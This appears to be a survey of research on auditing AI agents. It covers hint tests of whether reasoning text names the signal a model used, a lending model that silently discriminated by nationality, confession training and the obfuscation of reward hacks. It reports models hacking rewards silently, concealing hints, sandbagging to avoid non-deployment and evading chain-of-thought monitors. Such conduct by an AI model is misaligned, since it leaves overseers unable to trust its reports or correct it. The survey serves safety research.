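- No single decision is best in every environment.
- The observer knows the agent's utility function and which variables matter, including ones the agent can't see.

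Even then, the theorem holds only for "almost all" environments, because in a few finely balanced ones a variable can change without affecting the best decision. The recovered model also covers only the causes of the agent's utility. An agent that maximises closed tickets has to learn what keeps tickets closed, including solved problems and discouraging messages, but it needn't learn anything about whether customers renew their contracts.

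### Extensions of the theorem

The reviewer satisfies the assumption that its decision has no other effects, because signing off a ticket doesn't change whether the problem was solved. The original support agent doesn't satisfy it, because its message changes what customers do. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the theorem to agents whose actions affect their environment and gives an algorithm for recovering the causal model from the agents' decisions.

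Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, keep the environment fixed and vary the agent's goals. Suppose an observer wants to know how often an agent expects a booking system to accept a request. She offers it a choice of goals: make 100 requests and have at most k accepted, or make 100 and have more than k accepted. If the agent switches from one goal to the other when k is around 70, it is acting as if the acceptance rate is about 70%. For an agent that succeeds at least (1 − δ) times as often as the best possible agent on goals with up to n steps, the error in a recovered probability P is at most

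√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

With P = 0.5, n = 101 and a perfect agent, the error is at most about seven percentage points. An agent that optimizes only for the next step needs no model, and its choices reveal nothing about these probabilities.

Richens and colleagues tested the method in a simulated environment with 20 states and five actions. All of their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's main condition, but the recovered models were still accurate on average. The method's drawback for auditing is that an agent needs less causal knowledge to reach many goals in one environment than to cope with changes to that environment, and its choices may not show which of two variables that change together causes the other.

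Nayebi's *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) assumes only that an agent performs well on average, and it allows for agents that act partly at random or see only part of their environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) addresses similar cases. Nayebi also points out that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must learn a distinction its tasks never test. The support company's score was the same whether a customer's problem was solved or the customer had given up, so the agent could score highly without learning the difference.

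Most of these results treat the agent as a rule that takes a known task or environment as input. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) instead studies agents that observe only their own history, so anything they learn about the world has to be in their memory. This is closer to how an agent works on a long task.

### How far this applies to language-model agents

The theorem's main condition, that an agent make nearly the best decision after any change to any relevant variable, is probably too strong for the agents that companies use. The rival agents in Minecraft, for example, did badly after the recipes changed. Failing the condition is still informative, because an agent whose decisions become much worse after one particular change may have the wrong arrow there.

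The theorem also proves less about an agent's inner workings than its title suggests. It shows that the agent's decisions contain enough information to reconstruct a causal model. But Richens and colleagues say their version doesn't establish whether the agent uses such a model to plan, or what it knows in any deeper sense.

A bigger obstacle is that the observer must know the agent's utility function. With a language-model agent, the overseer is often trying to find out what it is really maximising. If the reviewer values sign-offs more than the company intended, an auditor who assumes the company's utilities will calculate the wrong p.

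The theorem recovers the true causal model because it assumes a competent agent, but an overseer wants to find the agent's mistakes. Richens and colleagues suggest that she instead assume the agent acts almost optimally according to its own model of the world. The same procedure then recovers that model, whether or not it is correct.

*Eliciting Causal Knowledge from Agents* (Ceriscioli, 2026) sets out a doctoral research programme on these problems. One part aims to find practical algorithms and the conditions under which they would work. Another concerns the causal beliefs of agents that don't act optimally, such as which parts of its environment an agent considers safe to manipulate. Ceriscioli's example, a controller that decides when to water a lawn, is much simpler than a language-model agent. In it, the month affects the rain, and the rain affects how wet the lawn is.

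Studying an agent's past decisions can't replace the experiments. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) describe a medical AI that chooses between two treatments and knows exactly how well each works under normal conditions. They construct two causal models that both fit everything an observer could see under those conditions. Then a second drug fixes every patient's blood pressure. Under one model, the first treatment now succeeds 20% of the time and the second 80%. Under the other, the rates are 80% and 40%. The better treatment therefore depends on which model is right, and the AI's past behaviour doesn't show which one it has learned. They also work out when an observer can at least rule out some of the AI's possible decisions, which is more likely if the new situation was already common in the data.

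### Cutting a stated link to see what the agent does

An overseer can use this idea without recovering the whole graph. If an agent states a link, she can work out how the agent should act when the link no longer holds, then test whether it does. Lumbroso's proposal to rerun a decision after changing the task relies on the same principle.

Suppose the reviewer says it signs off on closed tickets because customers with unsolved problems reopen them. The company disables reopening, tells the reviewer, and asks it for the probability that a ticket's problem is solved and for a decision on whether to sign off. If a wrong sign-off costs four times as much as a needless call, the reviewer should sign off only when that probability is above 80%.

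| Reported chance that the problem is solved | Decision | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Falls to about 72% | Phone | The reviewer acts on the link it stated |
| Falls to about 72% | Sign off | It has another reason, or isn't following the stated costs |
| Stays at about 90% | Sign off | It acts on its report, but has the wrong graph |
| Stays at about 90% | Phone | Something it hasn't reported affects its decision |

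An agent might also become more cautious after any announcement, so the company should also announce an irrelevant change, such as a new colour for the button. Because a language model's choices vary, the company would need about 20 runs with the button and 20 without to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in sign-offs from 90% to 50%. The test is easy to repeat because language models, unlike people, can face the same decision in fresh conversations without remembering the earlier ones.

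If the reviewer keeps reporting 90% and signing off, its decisions will match its reports, but the company will still need the phone calls to learn that the figure is wrong.

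## Planted hints as a test of whether reasoning text names the signal used

Many agents write out their reasoning before they act, and an overseer could check that text for the signal an agent relied on. If the support company's reviewer wrote "this ticket stayed closed, so the problem is probably solved" before each sign-off, the overseer wouldn't have to infer the link from its choices. But the reviewer could also write three paragraphs about the customer's log and then sign off because the ticket stayed closed. To measure how often models leave out the real reason, researchers need cases where they already know what changed the model's answer, which they can create by planting a hint.

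Anthropic's 2025 study *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* used multiple-choice questions from two standard tests, MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and GPQA (graduate-level science). The method works like this:

1. Ask the question without a hint and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a different option.
3. If the model switches to the hinted option, check whether its reasoning text mentions the hint.

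The hint is the only change to the prompt, so a switch to the hinted option is good evidence that the hint caused it. Some hints were correct and others were deliberately wrong. The milder ones attributed the answer to a Stanford professor or put it in what looked like the question's metadata. A more worrying type included a statement that the model had gained unauthorised access to the system, gave the answer, and left open whether the model should use the answer.

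| Share of cases in which the reasoning mentioned the hint | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all types of hint | 25% | 39% |
| The type that includes unauthorised access | 41% | 19% |

The reasoning texts that omitted the hint were on average much longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. Mentions also tended to be rarer on harder questions.

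Anthropic's researchers thought a model that relied more on its written reasoning might report hints more often. They trained an earlier version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on difficult maths and coding problems, rewarding it for correct final answers. The rate at which it reported hints rose at first, by 63% of its starting value on MMLU and 41% on GPQA. It then levelled off at 28% and 20% respectively, and much more training didn't raise it further.

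Another experiment is closer to the support agent's situation. The researchers planted reward hacks in training environments: a hint, such as a snippet of grading code, pointed to a wrong answer, and the model earned its reward by choosing that answer. The model learned to do this on more than 99% of prompts, but in more than half of the environments it mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. For example, when asked which of four things increases cancer risk, such a model might follow a hint to "fish" and write a long medical argument that fish increases the risk. It has learned to act on a proxy, the answer the grader expects, but an overseer who reads its reasoning finds only the medical argument.

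### Rates for newer models

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the hint test on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 of 35,856 attempts. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size predicted it poorly.

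| What the hint told the model | Acknowledged |
|---|---|
| It chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata lists this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this letter | 77.7% |
| This comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4% |

Models acknowledged hints that sound like cheating most often, and hints to defer to an expert or to their own supposed earlier answer least often. This is a problem for auditing assumed links, because an assumption like "closed tickets are solved tickets" doesn't sound like cheating either. A high overall rate can also hide a low rate for one type of hint. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged 84.9% of hints overall but only 16.7% of those about an earlier answer.

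Young measured 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, the same model that scored 39% in Anthropic's study, so these figures don't show that models have become far more open since 2025. Young's likely explanations for the difference are that the new hints were more explicit, that the online version of R1 may have changed, and that the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement. Comparisons within Young's study give better evidence of improvement. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale scored 15 points higher than the older R1, and Qwen3.5-27B scored 12 points higher than the older QwQ-32B, but these are only two pairs of models.

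The scoring method can affect the measured rate as much as the choice of model does. Young also scored the same texts with a program that looked for keywords and passed unclear cases to a panel of three AI judges. That raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%, and the rate for the professor hint from 53.9% to 97.3%. The program gave credit for any mention of the professor's opinion, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 had to decide whether the reasoning depended on it. In a companion paper on the same cases, Young (2026) argues that faithfulness is therefore not an objective property of a model that a single number can express.

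Final answers mention the hint much less often than the reasoning does. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports a search for words related to the hint in 10,506 cases where a hint had changed the answer. In 55.4% of them, the words appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer, and the reverse happened in only 0.5%. An overseer who read only the answers would have found none of these words in 67% of cases, compared with 12% for one who read only the reasoning.

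*CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* (Dhoot, 2026) gives a related measure for 11 models, including newer closed ones. For each model, Dhoot selected 60 GPQA questions that the model had answered correctly in at least two of four attempts, then planted a wrong answer in a metadata tag. The measure is the rate at which the model chose that answer without mentioning the tag, minus the rate at which it chose the same answer with no hint. The difference was 3 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B and Nvidia's Nemotron3-120B, and 38 points for GPT-5.5. In one text Dhoot quotes, Claude Opus 4.8 concludes that the answer should be A, then writes, "Let me reconsider the biology to justify D."

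Gemini 3 Flash followed hints most often but was only average at concealing them, while GPT-5.5 concealed them most often but followed them only moderately often. An overseer therefore needs to know both rates. Some of the apparent concealment may come from summarization, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google show users only a summary of their newest models' reasoning, which could omit a hint that the full text mentions. None of these studies covers the strongest models available in late 2026.

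### A lending model that never named its only criterion

An agent may also learn to rely on a proxy during training, with no hint in the prompt. *Do models say what they learn?*, a write-up of preliminary research, describes training a small chat model, Qwen-2.5-7B, to judge invented loan applications. Each application listed the person's age, gender, education, occupation, nationality, income and expenses. The model was prompted to assess whether the applicant was likely to repay, but it was rewarded for approving every Canadian and rejecting every American.

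The model learned this rule within about 150 training steps and then followed it in about 99.5% of 2,000 new cases. It never gave nationality as a factor in its decision. The word "Canadian" or "American" appeared in 43.9% of its responses, barely more than the 42.8% before training, and usually where the model was restating the application.

Two of the applications were identical except for nationality. In both, the applicant was a 65-year-old administrator who earned $63,265 a year and spent $64,355. The model wrote that the Canadian's loan was small relative to income and that the shortfall was a minor concern. It wrote that the American's loan was a significant share of income, that retirement might be near and that the risk of default was relatively high. Each text reads like an ordinary lending decision, so an overseer would probably have noticed the problem only by comparing the two.

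Training can reinforce only what a model already does sometimes, and this one apparently never started citing nationality. Its earlier training may have discouraged it from openly discriminating, but that probably isn't the whole explanation. The researchers also tried rules based on details a lender could more reasonably cite, such as age, education and occupation. The model learned nearly all of these rules but still named the deciding detail fairly rarely. The main exception was a rule that approved people whose income exceeded their expenses. These additional results are less certain, because it is hard to define when a text "uses" a detail that it lists among several others.

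The researchers then checked whether the reasoning text affected the decision. They took 1,200 responses that didn't mention nationality, swapped the nationality in the application, kept the original reasoning and had the model make its recommendation again. About 85% of the recommendations stayed the same.

```
nationality ---> reasoning text ---> recommendation
     |                                     ^
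     +-------------------------------------+
```

Most of nationality's influence on the recommendation therefore went through the reasoning text. Nationality affected how favourably the model described the applicant, and the description largely determined the recommendation.

### Whether omitting a hint makes reasoning unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the hint test counts an explanation as unfaithful when it may only be incomplete. Many parts of a language model work in parallel, and a text that compresses their computation into a sequence of sentences will always leave something out. It can omit the hint and still describe reasoning that helped produce the answer. The test can also wrongly pass a text that mentions the hint when the hint didn't decide the answer.

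Zaman and Srivastava first ran the hint test on three small models with three to eight billion parameters each. The test classed at least 80% of the reasoning texts as unfaithful, about as many as in earlier studies. They then examined those texts using other methods.

One test corrupted the reasoning text by replacing all of it with three dots, then checked whether the answer changed. In many settings it changed in more than 20% of cases, and in one setting in 60%. Another test adjusted the model's parameters to make it unlearn a single reasoning step, then checked whether its answer changed. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the reasoning texts that could be tested this way contained a step whose unlearning changed the answer.

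They also sampled many responses to the same question and estimated the chance that at least one of k responses mentioned the hint. With the professor hint and 16 responses, the chance was almost 90% for Gemma-3-4B and below 50% for the other two models. They interpret the increase as a sign that the reasoning is incomplete rather than unfaithful. But a mention in some other sample is little help to an overseer, who usually has only the one response that led to the action. If each response independently had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of 16 would mention it 89% of the time, but any single response would omit it 87% of the time.

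Their most persuasive evidence comes from causal mediation analysis, which separates the two routes in the lending graph, with a hint in place of nationality. Call the text that the model writes without the hint the old text, and the one it writes after seeing the hint the new text. If p is the probability that the model gives the hinted answer, then

direct effect = p(hint, old text) − p(no hint, old text)

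indirect effect = p(no hint, new text) − p(no hint, old text)

Suppose p is 10% with no hint and the old text. If p rises to 40% with the hint and the old text, the direct effect is 30 percentage points. If p is 35% with no hint and the new text, the indirect effect is 25 points, and the new text must be influencing the answer even though it doesn't mention the hint.

With the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on all three question sets. When the metadata gave the answer outright, the direct effect was generally larger, which suggests the model wrote its reasoning to fit an answer it already had. When the hint was a subtle pattern of black squares marking the answers, more of the effect went through the text. Two larger models gave broadly similar results, although with the metadata hint, Qwen-3-32B's reasoning made the hinted answer less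 likely.

In this study, only 36% of the mentions the judge reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. Zaman and Srivastava therefore repeated the corruption and unlearning tests on texts that contained no words from the hint, and their findings held.

Zaman and Srivastava are right that a missing mention doesn't prove the text had no effect on the answer. But the lending model's text strongly affected its decisions and still left out the fact that a bank's overseer would most need to know. They also describe the hint test as a useful measure of whether a model reports a known influence, which is the more relevant property for auditing an assumed link. The support company needs to know whether its reviewer signed off because the ticket was closed, but it doesn't need a complete account of the reviewer's computation.

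### When a model needs its written reasoning

METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* likewise argues that most safety analyses don't need reasoning text to be completely faithful. It suggests treating the text as a scratchpad that helps a model with tasks requiring memory or planning. An overseer can then ask about monitorability, meaning how accurately a reader of the text can predict a particular property of the agent's behavior, such as which signal influenced it.

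Hint tests may be too easy to be informative if a model uses its text as a scratchpad. A model can copy a letter from a metadata tag without working anything out, so it doesn't need to write about the tag. Anthropic acknowledged this limitation in its own study. Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that failures to mention a hint occur when the model could have answered without writing, and that the text becomes monitorable when the model needs it to reach an answer.

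Dhoot tested this argument with hints that require a calculation. One tells the model to number the letters from A = 0 and says the correct answer is (X + D) mod 4. X is 23 and D is 3, so the sum is 26. Dividing 26 by 4 leaves a remainder of 2, so the hint points to C. With such hints, no model's rate of silently choosing the hinted answer was more than 5 points above its rate without a hint. When models followed the hint, they did the calculation openly.

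This is encouraging, but models may have ignored the harder hints because they couldn't decode them or weren't inclined to try. Which tasks need written working also depends on the model. Most of the 11 models needed it to multiply multi-digit numbers, but Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 didn't. Even when models could have decoded a hint silently, they usually showed their working, and concealment stayed below 30% for every combination of model and type of calculation. Dhoot suspects that models learned the habit of showing their working in training, and warns that it could disappear if developers trained them to evade monitors.

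*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, October 2026) showed that a model may need to write out its reasoning for the task as a whole without needing to write about the signal an overseer is looking for. The paper distinguishes four levels, which the support company's reviewer can illustrate.

| Level | What the model needs written reasoning for | Invented example |
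|---|---|---|
| 0 | Possibly nothing | The reviewer could sign off at once and justify it afterwards |
| 1 | Reaching the answer | It has to work through a long log, but can take the closed status into account separately |
| 2 | Processing the signal as well | The closed status makes it read the whole log more favourably |
| 3 | Several consecutive steps mainly about the signal | It works out how to word a message so that the ticket stays closed |

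To measure failures, Bürger and colleagues remove one piece of information from a prompt and see how much less often the model gives a particular answer. If p₁ is the rate with the information and p₀ the rate without it, then at least

R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

of those answers must have depended on it, assuming the information doesn't displace other routes to the same answer. If the reviewer signs off 80% of tickets when the log includes the closed status and 60% when it doesn't, R is 25%. Should only 5% of its sign-off texts give the closed status as a reason, its monitorability score would be 0.05 / 0.25 = 0.2. Any score below 1 means that the model reports the influence less often than it must have occurred.

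They applied this to Qwen3-8B on a task with ten possible thyroid diagnoses and 22 facts about each patient. They kept only cases in which the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis without written reasoning. The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of its correct answers and an entry called "query on thyroxine" at least 24%, but the model almost never cited either as a reason.

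The model might have considered these facts only at the end, after reasoning through everything else in writing. To check, the researchers inserted the missing fact at the point in each text where the model settled on its answer, leaving the earlier reasoning unchanged. This produced only 7% of the usual effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine entry, so most of the influence came through the reasoning itself, as in the lending model.

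A patient's sex is legitimate medical evidence, but a model, like a doctor, might leave it out because it seems too ordinary to mention. An agent might omit an assumed link for the same reason. The study covers harmless tasks and models with at most 31 billion parameters. Its score applies to a set of texts, so it can't identify which individual answers a fact influenced. Bürger and colleagues expect reasoning to become monitorable when the signal itself needs enough consecutive steps. If so, the reasoning of the support company's agent is more likely to reveal a plan to discourage customers than the simple assumption that a closed ticket is a solved one.

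### Whether a reader can tell which steps mattered

Even when a text names the right signal, an overseer has to pick it out from sentences that had little effect. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, score each reasoning step by slightly changing its numbers and measuring how far the model's confidence in its final answer moves. They do this with the earlier steps intact and again with those steps altered, then average the sizes of the two changes. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, about 35% of the steps written by Kimi-K2.6 moved its confidence by half a percentage point or less, compared with nearly 60% for the smaller Qwen3.6-35B. These steps included calculations and passages in which the model appeared to check its own work.

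Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can identify which steps in a reasoning text influence later ones. They took texts from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3-32B, removed one sentence at a time and had the model regenerate a later sentence. If the new version clearly differed in meaning, the removed sentence had influenced the original. The settings added no deliberate randomness, so the removal should explain any difference.

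They then showed 80 people with university degrees 50 such cases. Each person read the reasoning up to a target sentence and had to pick the influential sentence from four earlier ones. As a hint, each person also saw how the target sentence would begin if the influential one were missing.

In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the task is to find how far he runs in a week. The target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct choice is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," although the earlier sentence that restates the problem, including the 60 metres, is a natural choice.

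On average, people got 29% right, against 25% for guessing, which is about two extra correct answers out of 50. Nobody reached 50%. Taking more time didn't help, and neither did a technical background or experience with AI. People got 37.8% right on DeepSeek-R1's texts but 20.9% on Qwen's, which is worse than guessing.

Pooling people's judgements helped somewhat. On 25 of the 50 questions, at least half of the participants chose the same sentence. Those majority choices were almost certainly correct on 10 of the 25 questions, or 40%. The introduction, results and discussion all give that figure, but the abstract gives 42%, which would be 10.5 questions.

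These results probably don't carry over directly to agents at work. The problems came from GSM8K and were primary-school arithmetic that both models found easy. All the facts are in the question, so deleting a sentence that repeats them may change nothing, while deleting "let me break this down" can change how the next sentence begins. A reader could fail to predict that and still understand why the model got its answer. An agent on a long task may discover an important fact halfway through and write it down only once, which might make that sentence easier for a reader to spot, but the reader would also have many more sentences to choose from. Levy and colleagues expect the problem to persist in other fields, but they tested only arithmetic.

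An overseer can also run the removal test herself if she can edit an agent's reasoning and restart the agent from that point. At the support company, she would delete the reviewer's sentence about the closed ticket and see whether the reviewer still signs off. She would also have to remove the closed status from the log, or the reviewer could read it there again.

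## Training models to admit which signal they acted on

Hint tests measure how often a model names the signal behind its answer without having been trained to do so. Developers can also try to train models to name it, but they can reward an admission only if they can tell that it is true, and they can most easily check signals they already know about.

### Teaching a model to name a cue before it learns to exploit it

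Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, expect models to keep finding flaws in their rewards, so they tried to make a model say when it exploits one. They call their method verbalisation fine-tuning. They used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open-weight model, and exam questions with planted cues that always pointed to a wrong answer:

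1. Use a hint test to find cases in which a cue changed the answer but the reasoning didn't give it as a reason.
2. Take the reasoning the model wrote without the cue, and have a stronger model edit it lightly so that it ends with the cued answer and says why.
3. Train the small model to imitate the edited texts, mixed with examples in which the cue made no difference and the reasoning ignores it.

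In one example, a question on constitutional law, the model's original reasoning chose C. Turpin and colleagues added a statement that an earlier response had suggested B and that this was influencing the analysis, then changed the answer to B. They edited reasoning the model had written without a cue because a cue often distorts what the model writes after seeing it, much as nationality affected the lending model's descriptions of applicants.

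The fine-tuning covered only two kinds of cue: a black square beside an answer, and a wrong first answer that the researchers had written as if it were the model's own. The model then went through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out responses and becomes more likely to repeat what earned a reward. Nine out of ten questions had a cue pointing to a wrong answer, and the researchers rewarded the model for giving that answer. The rest had no cue, and they rewarded it for the correct answer. This stage used seven kinds of cue, five of them new to the model, and the reward did not depend on whether the model's reasoning mentioned the cue.

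Two comparison models went through the same reinforcement learning, one with no preparation and one that had first learned to ignore cues. The table gives averages for the five new cues. The middle columns show how often the reasoning mentioned a cue's influence, among answers that a cue had influenced.

| Preparation | Admitted the cue, before reinforcement learning | Admitted the cue, afterwards | Followed the cue silently afterwards, as a share of all responses |
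|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 12% | 88% |
| Learned to ignore cues | 4% | 1% | 99% |
| Learned to mention cues | 43% | 94% | 6% |

Turpin and colleagues give the 12% figure in their introduction but 11% in their abstract and results. All three models ended up following the cues almost every time. The last column multiplies the rate of following cues by the share of those cases without an admission. For the model that had learned to mention cues, the result is about 1.00 × (1 − 0.94) = 0.06.

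Before reinforcement learning, the model trained to ignore cues silently followed one in 2.5% of its responses, compared with 6% for the model trained to mention them. Reinforcement learning then rewarded following cues, so the model trained to ignore them learned to follow them again, and it hardly ever mentioned them. Training a model to mention cues doesn't conflict with such a reward, because the model can follow a cue and say so.

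The rise from 43% to 94% is more surprising, since nothing rewarded the admissions. Turpin and colleagues propose that a model that already talks about cues can more easily learn to exploit them by talking about them. After the fine-tuning, many of the responses that earned the reward also named the cue, so the reward strengthened both exploiting the cue and naming it. The lending model apparently had no habit of naming cues for its training to strengthen.

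Reinforcement learning also made the admissions less informative. Before it, the model often named the answer its own analysis favoured. Afterwards, most admissions resembled "I notice I have a hint that the correct answer is C". An overseer can learn from this what the signal was, but not whether the model would have answered differently without it.

A model could also get a high score by admitting everything. To check for this, Turpin and colleagues averaged how often the model admitted a cue that had influenced it and how often it stayed silent about one that hadn't. Guessing would score 50%. The model scored 68% before reinforcement learning and up to 77% during it, but 57% towards the end, when it was mentioning the cue almost every time. Those mentions were accurate because the cue decided every answer in that environment. But if the support company's reviewing agent mentioned in every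 sign-off that the ticket was closed, nobody could tell which sign-offs had depended on it.

In a further test, the researchers also left three of the new cues out of the reinforcement learning. The models still learned to follow them, but the model trained to mention cues followed them without saying so in 15% of responses, compared with 63% for the model without that training. This is encouraging, although Turpin and colleagues point out that the new cues were all fairly similar to the old ones. Each pointed to one answer in a list. An assumption such as "closed tickets are solved tickets" may be too different for the training to carry over, and the company could write training examples about that assumption only after discovering it.

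On harder tasks, a model may have to reason in writing to find a reward hack, so training it to write about hacks may also lead it to find some it would otherwise have missed.

### A second output that earns its reward by being honest

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a different approach, in which the model gives its answer as usual and then writes a separate report on it. OpenAI calls the report a confession and trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking, then one of its leading models, to produce it on request. The report contains:

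- every objective the answer should have met, including unstated ones
- an assessment of whether the answer met each one, with evidence
- any uncertainties, ambiguities or difficult judgement calls.

During training, an AI grader scores the report for completeness and accuracy. That score does not affect the reward for the answer, so an admission does not lower that reward. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares this to a tip line on which the model can turn itself in and still keep the reward it got by cheating. SatisFix tried to make admissions useful to a coding agent through the wording of a question, whereas confession training uses the reward.

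OpenAI tested the model on tasks meant to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. That is a share of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well, so it doesn't show how much of the misbehaviour went unreported. If the model misbehaved in half of all cases, it confessed in about 91% of those. If it misbehaved in a tenth of all cases, it confessed in 56% of those.

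In one experiment, the model had to write texts with exact sentence lengths, such as a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. A weaker model that was poor at counting graded both the texts and the confessions. The writing model learned to put "(12)" or "(18)" after a sentence whatever its real length, and the grader caught fewer and fewer failures. Yet the confessions became more accurate under the same grader, until the model was admitting nearly every failure.

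Barak and colleagues explain this with arithmetic. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a task properly and a 50% chance of fooling the grader with a hack, so it does better by hacking. If denying the hack in its confession would also fool the grader half the time, the model does better by admitting it, provided the grader accepts true admissions more than half the time. That is likely, because the model can show exactly how it cheated. For example, a grader that would never have counted every word in a letter can count the words in one sentence if the model identifies it in its confession.

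In follow-up work with a newer training run, Barak and colleagues compared the model's confessions before and after training. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well. When it had misbehaved, training made it more likely to state that the misbehaviour had caused an objective to fail, and less likely to say it was unsure whether the misbehaviour had happened. An overseer would welcome this change, but it could reflect more thorough reporting as easily as greater honesty.

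### When the model doesn't know it is wrong

OpenAI also examined the cases where the trained model broke an instruction and didn't confess. In almost all of them the model was confused, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because it hadn't realised it had made a mistake. Barak and colleagues likewise report that honest confusion leads to more failed confessions than deliberate misbehaviour does.

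This is good for catching cheats. It is much less helpful for auditing assumed links, because an agent that relies on a false link often has no idea that it is false. Suppose two reviewing agents sign off the same unsolved ticket, and both confess honestly:

| | A reviewer that saw the problem was unsolved | A reviewer that thinks closed tickets are solved |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Sign off only solved problems | Sign off only solved problems |
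| Result | Not met | Met |
| Evidence | The log contains no fix | The customer didn't reopen the ticket |

The mistaken reviewer's report would pass any test of honesty, and the assumed link appears in its line of evidence. But an overseer would find that line only by reading reports of success as well as reports of failure. The list of judgement calls might also help, if the reviewer recognised that it had made one.

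A confession can also describe what a model did but omit the reason. One test checks whether the model will get questions wrong on purpose when told that it won't be deployed if it scores above 50%. Training seemed to make the confessions worse on this test. Barak and colleagues read them and found that most of the apparent failures were borderline, because the model admitted submitting incorrect answers without saying that it wanted to stay under the threshold. Someone auditing a link most needs to know that reason.

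Barak and colleagues also gave confessions to monitors, AI models that read another model's work and flag problems. When monitors had to judge whether a hint or bias had influenced an answer, they often did worse with the confession than with the reasoning text, though confessions helped in some cases. The researchers were not surprised, because a confession covers broken instructions, and following a hint doesn't necessarily break any.

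They suggest using both confessions and the model's written reasoning. A confession follows a fixed format, so a model might answer every question in it honestly and still leave out something nobody thought to ask about, which can turn up in free-form reasoning. But confessions worked even when the model had written no reasoning before its answer, so they might remain useful if future models stop reasoning in readable text.

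### From quiz mistakes to hidden objectives

A habit of admitting small errors can carry over to much more serious admissions. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations about school-level facts. The assistant gave a wrong answer in half of them. The user then asked whether the answer was true, and the assistant always replied honestly.

Li and colleagues then gave the model longer tasks of 20 to 150 turns, with a hidden objective and instructions to keep it secret. In one task, the model booked flights for visitors to a conference, and the hidden objective was to use only American Airlines even though its flights were far more expensive. Afterwards, the researchers asked the model whether it had hidden goals.

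Without the fine-tuning, the model always denied having a hidden goal, so its F1 score was 0. The fine-tuned model scored 0.98, and it falsely claimed a hidden goal in at most 1% of the cases where it had none. When the researchers asked follow-up questions, it revealed between 28% and 100% of the goal's details, depending on the task, while the original model revealed none.

The training on quiz questions generalised a long way, but the hidden objective was in the model's instructions, so the model only had to repeat what it could still read. Li and colleagues note that it reported what it had been told to do, whether or not it had succeeded. No instruction tells the support agent that customers who stay silent are satisfied, so the agent would have to recognise its own assumption before it could report it.

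The results were also weaker when the question was whether the model's behaviour might cause harm, partly because some of the objectives, such as booking overpriced flights, weren't obviously harmful. An assumed link might not seem harmful either, so an overseer would probably learn more by asking the reviewer what it treated as evidence of a solved problem than by asking whether it had done anything wrong.

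### What happens when an admission is costly

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) warns developers against penalising reasoning text in which a model openly plans a reward hack. A little of this pressure improved the agents, but with too much, they kept hacking and stopped writing about it. The paper suggests that developers may have to leave the reasoning text alone, even if that makes their models somewhat less capable or more expensive to run.

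Google later estimated the effect of such pressure by analysing a small training run that was not part of any production model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*:

| Over the course of training | Change |
|---|---|
| Words about hacking in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Signs of hacking in the solutions | Up 26% |
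| Share of hacks the model didn't mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

If the signs of hacking in the solutions track the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to about 46. Mentions of hacking had been a proxy for hacking, but under pressure on its reasoning the model mentioned hacks less without hacking less. Anyone who tracked only the mentions would have thought the problem was shrinking. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks at about the same rate, which is good evidence that the pressure caused the change.

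Developers can put this pressure on the reasoning text without noticing. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* discusses Anthropic's disclosure that its reward function had been given the reasoning text in about 8% of the training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same error affected two earlier models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

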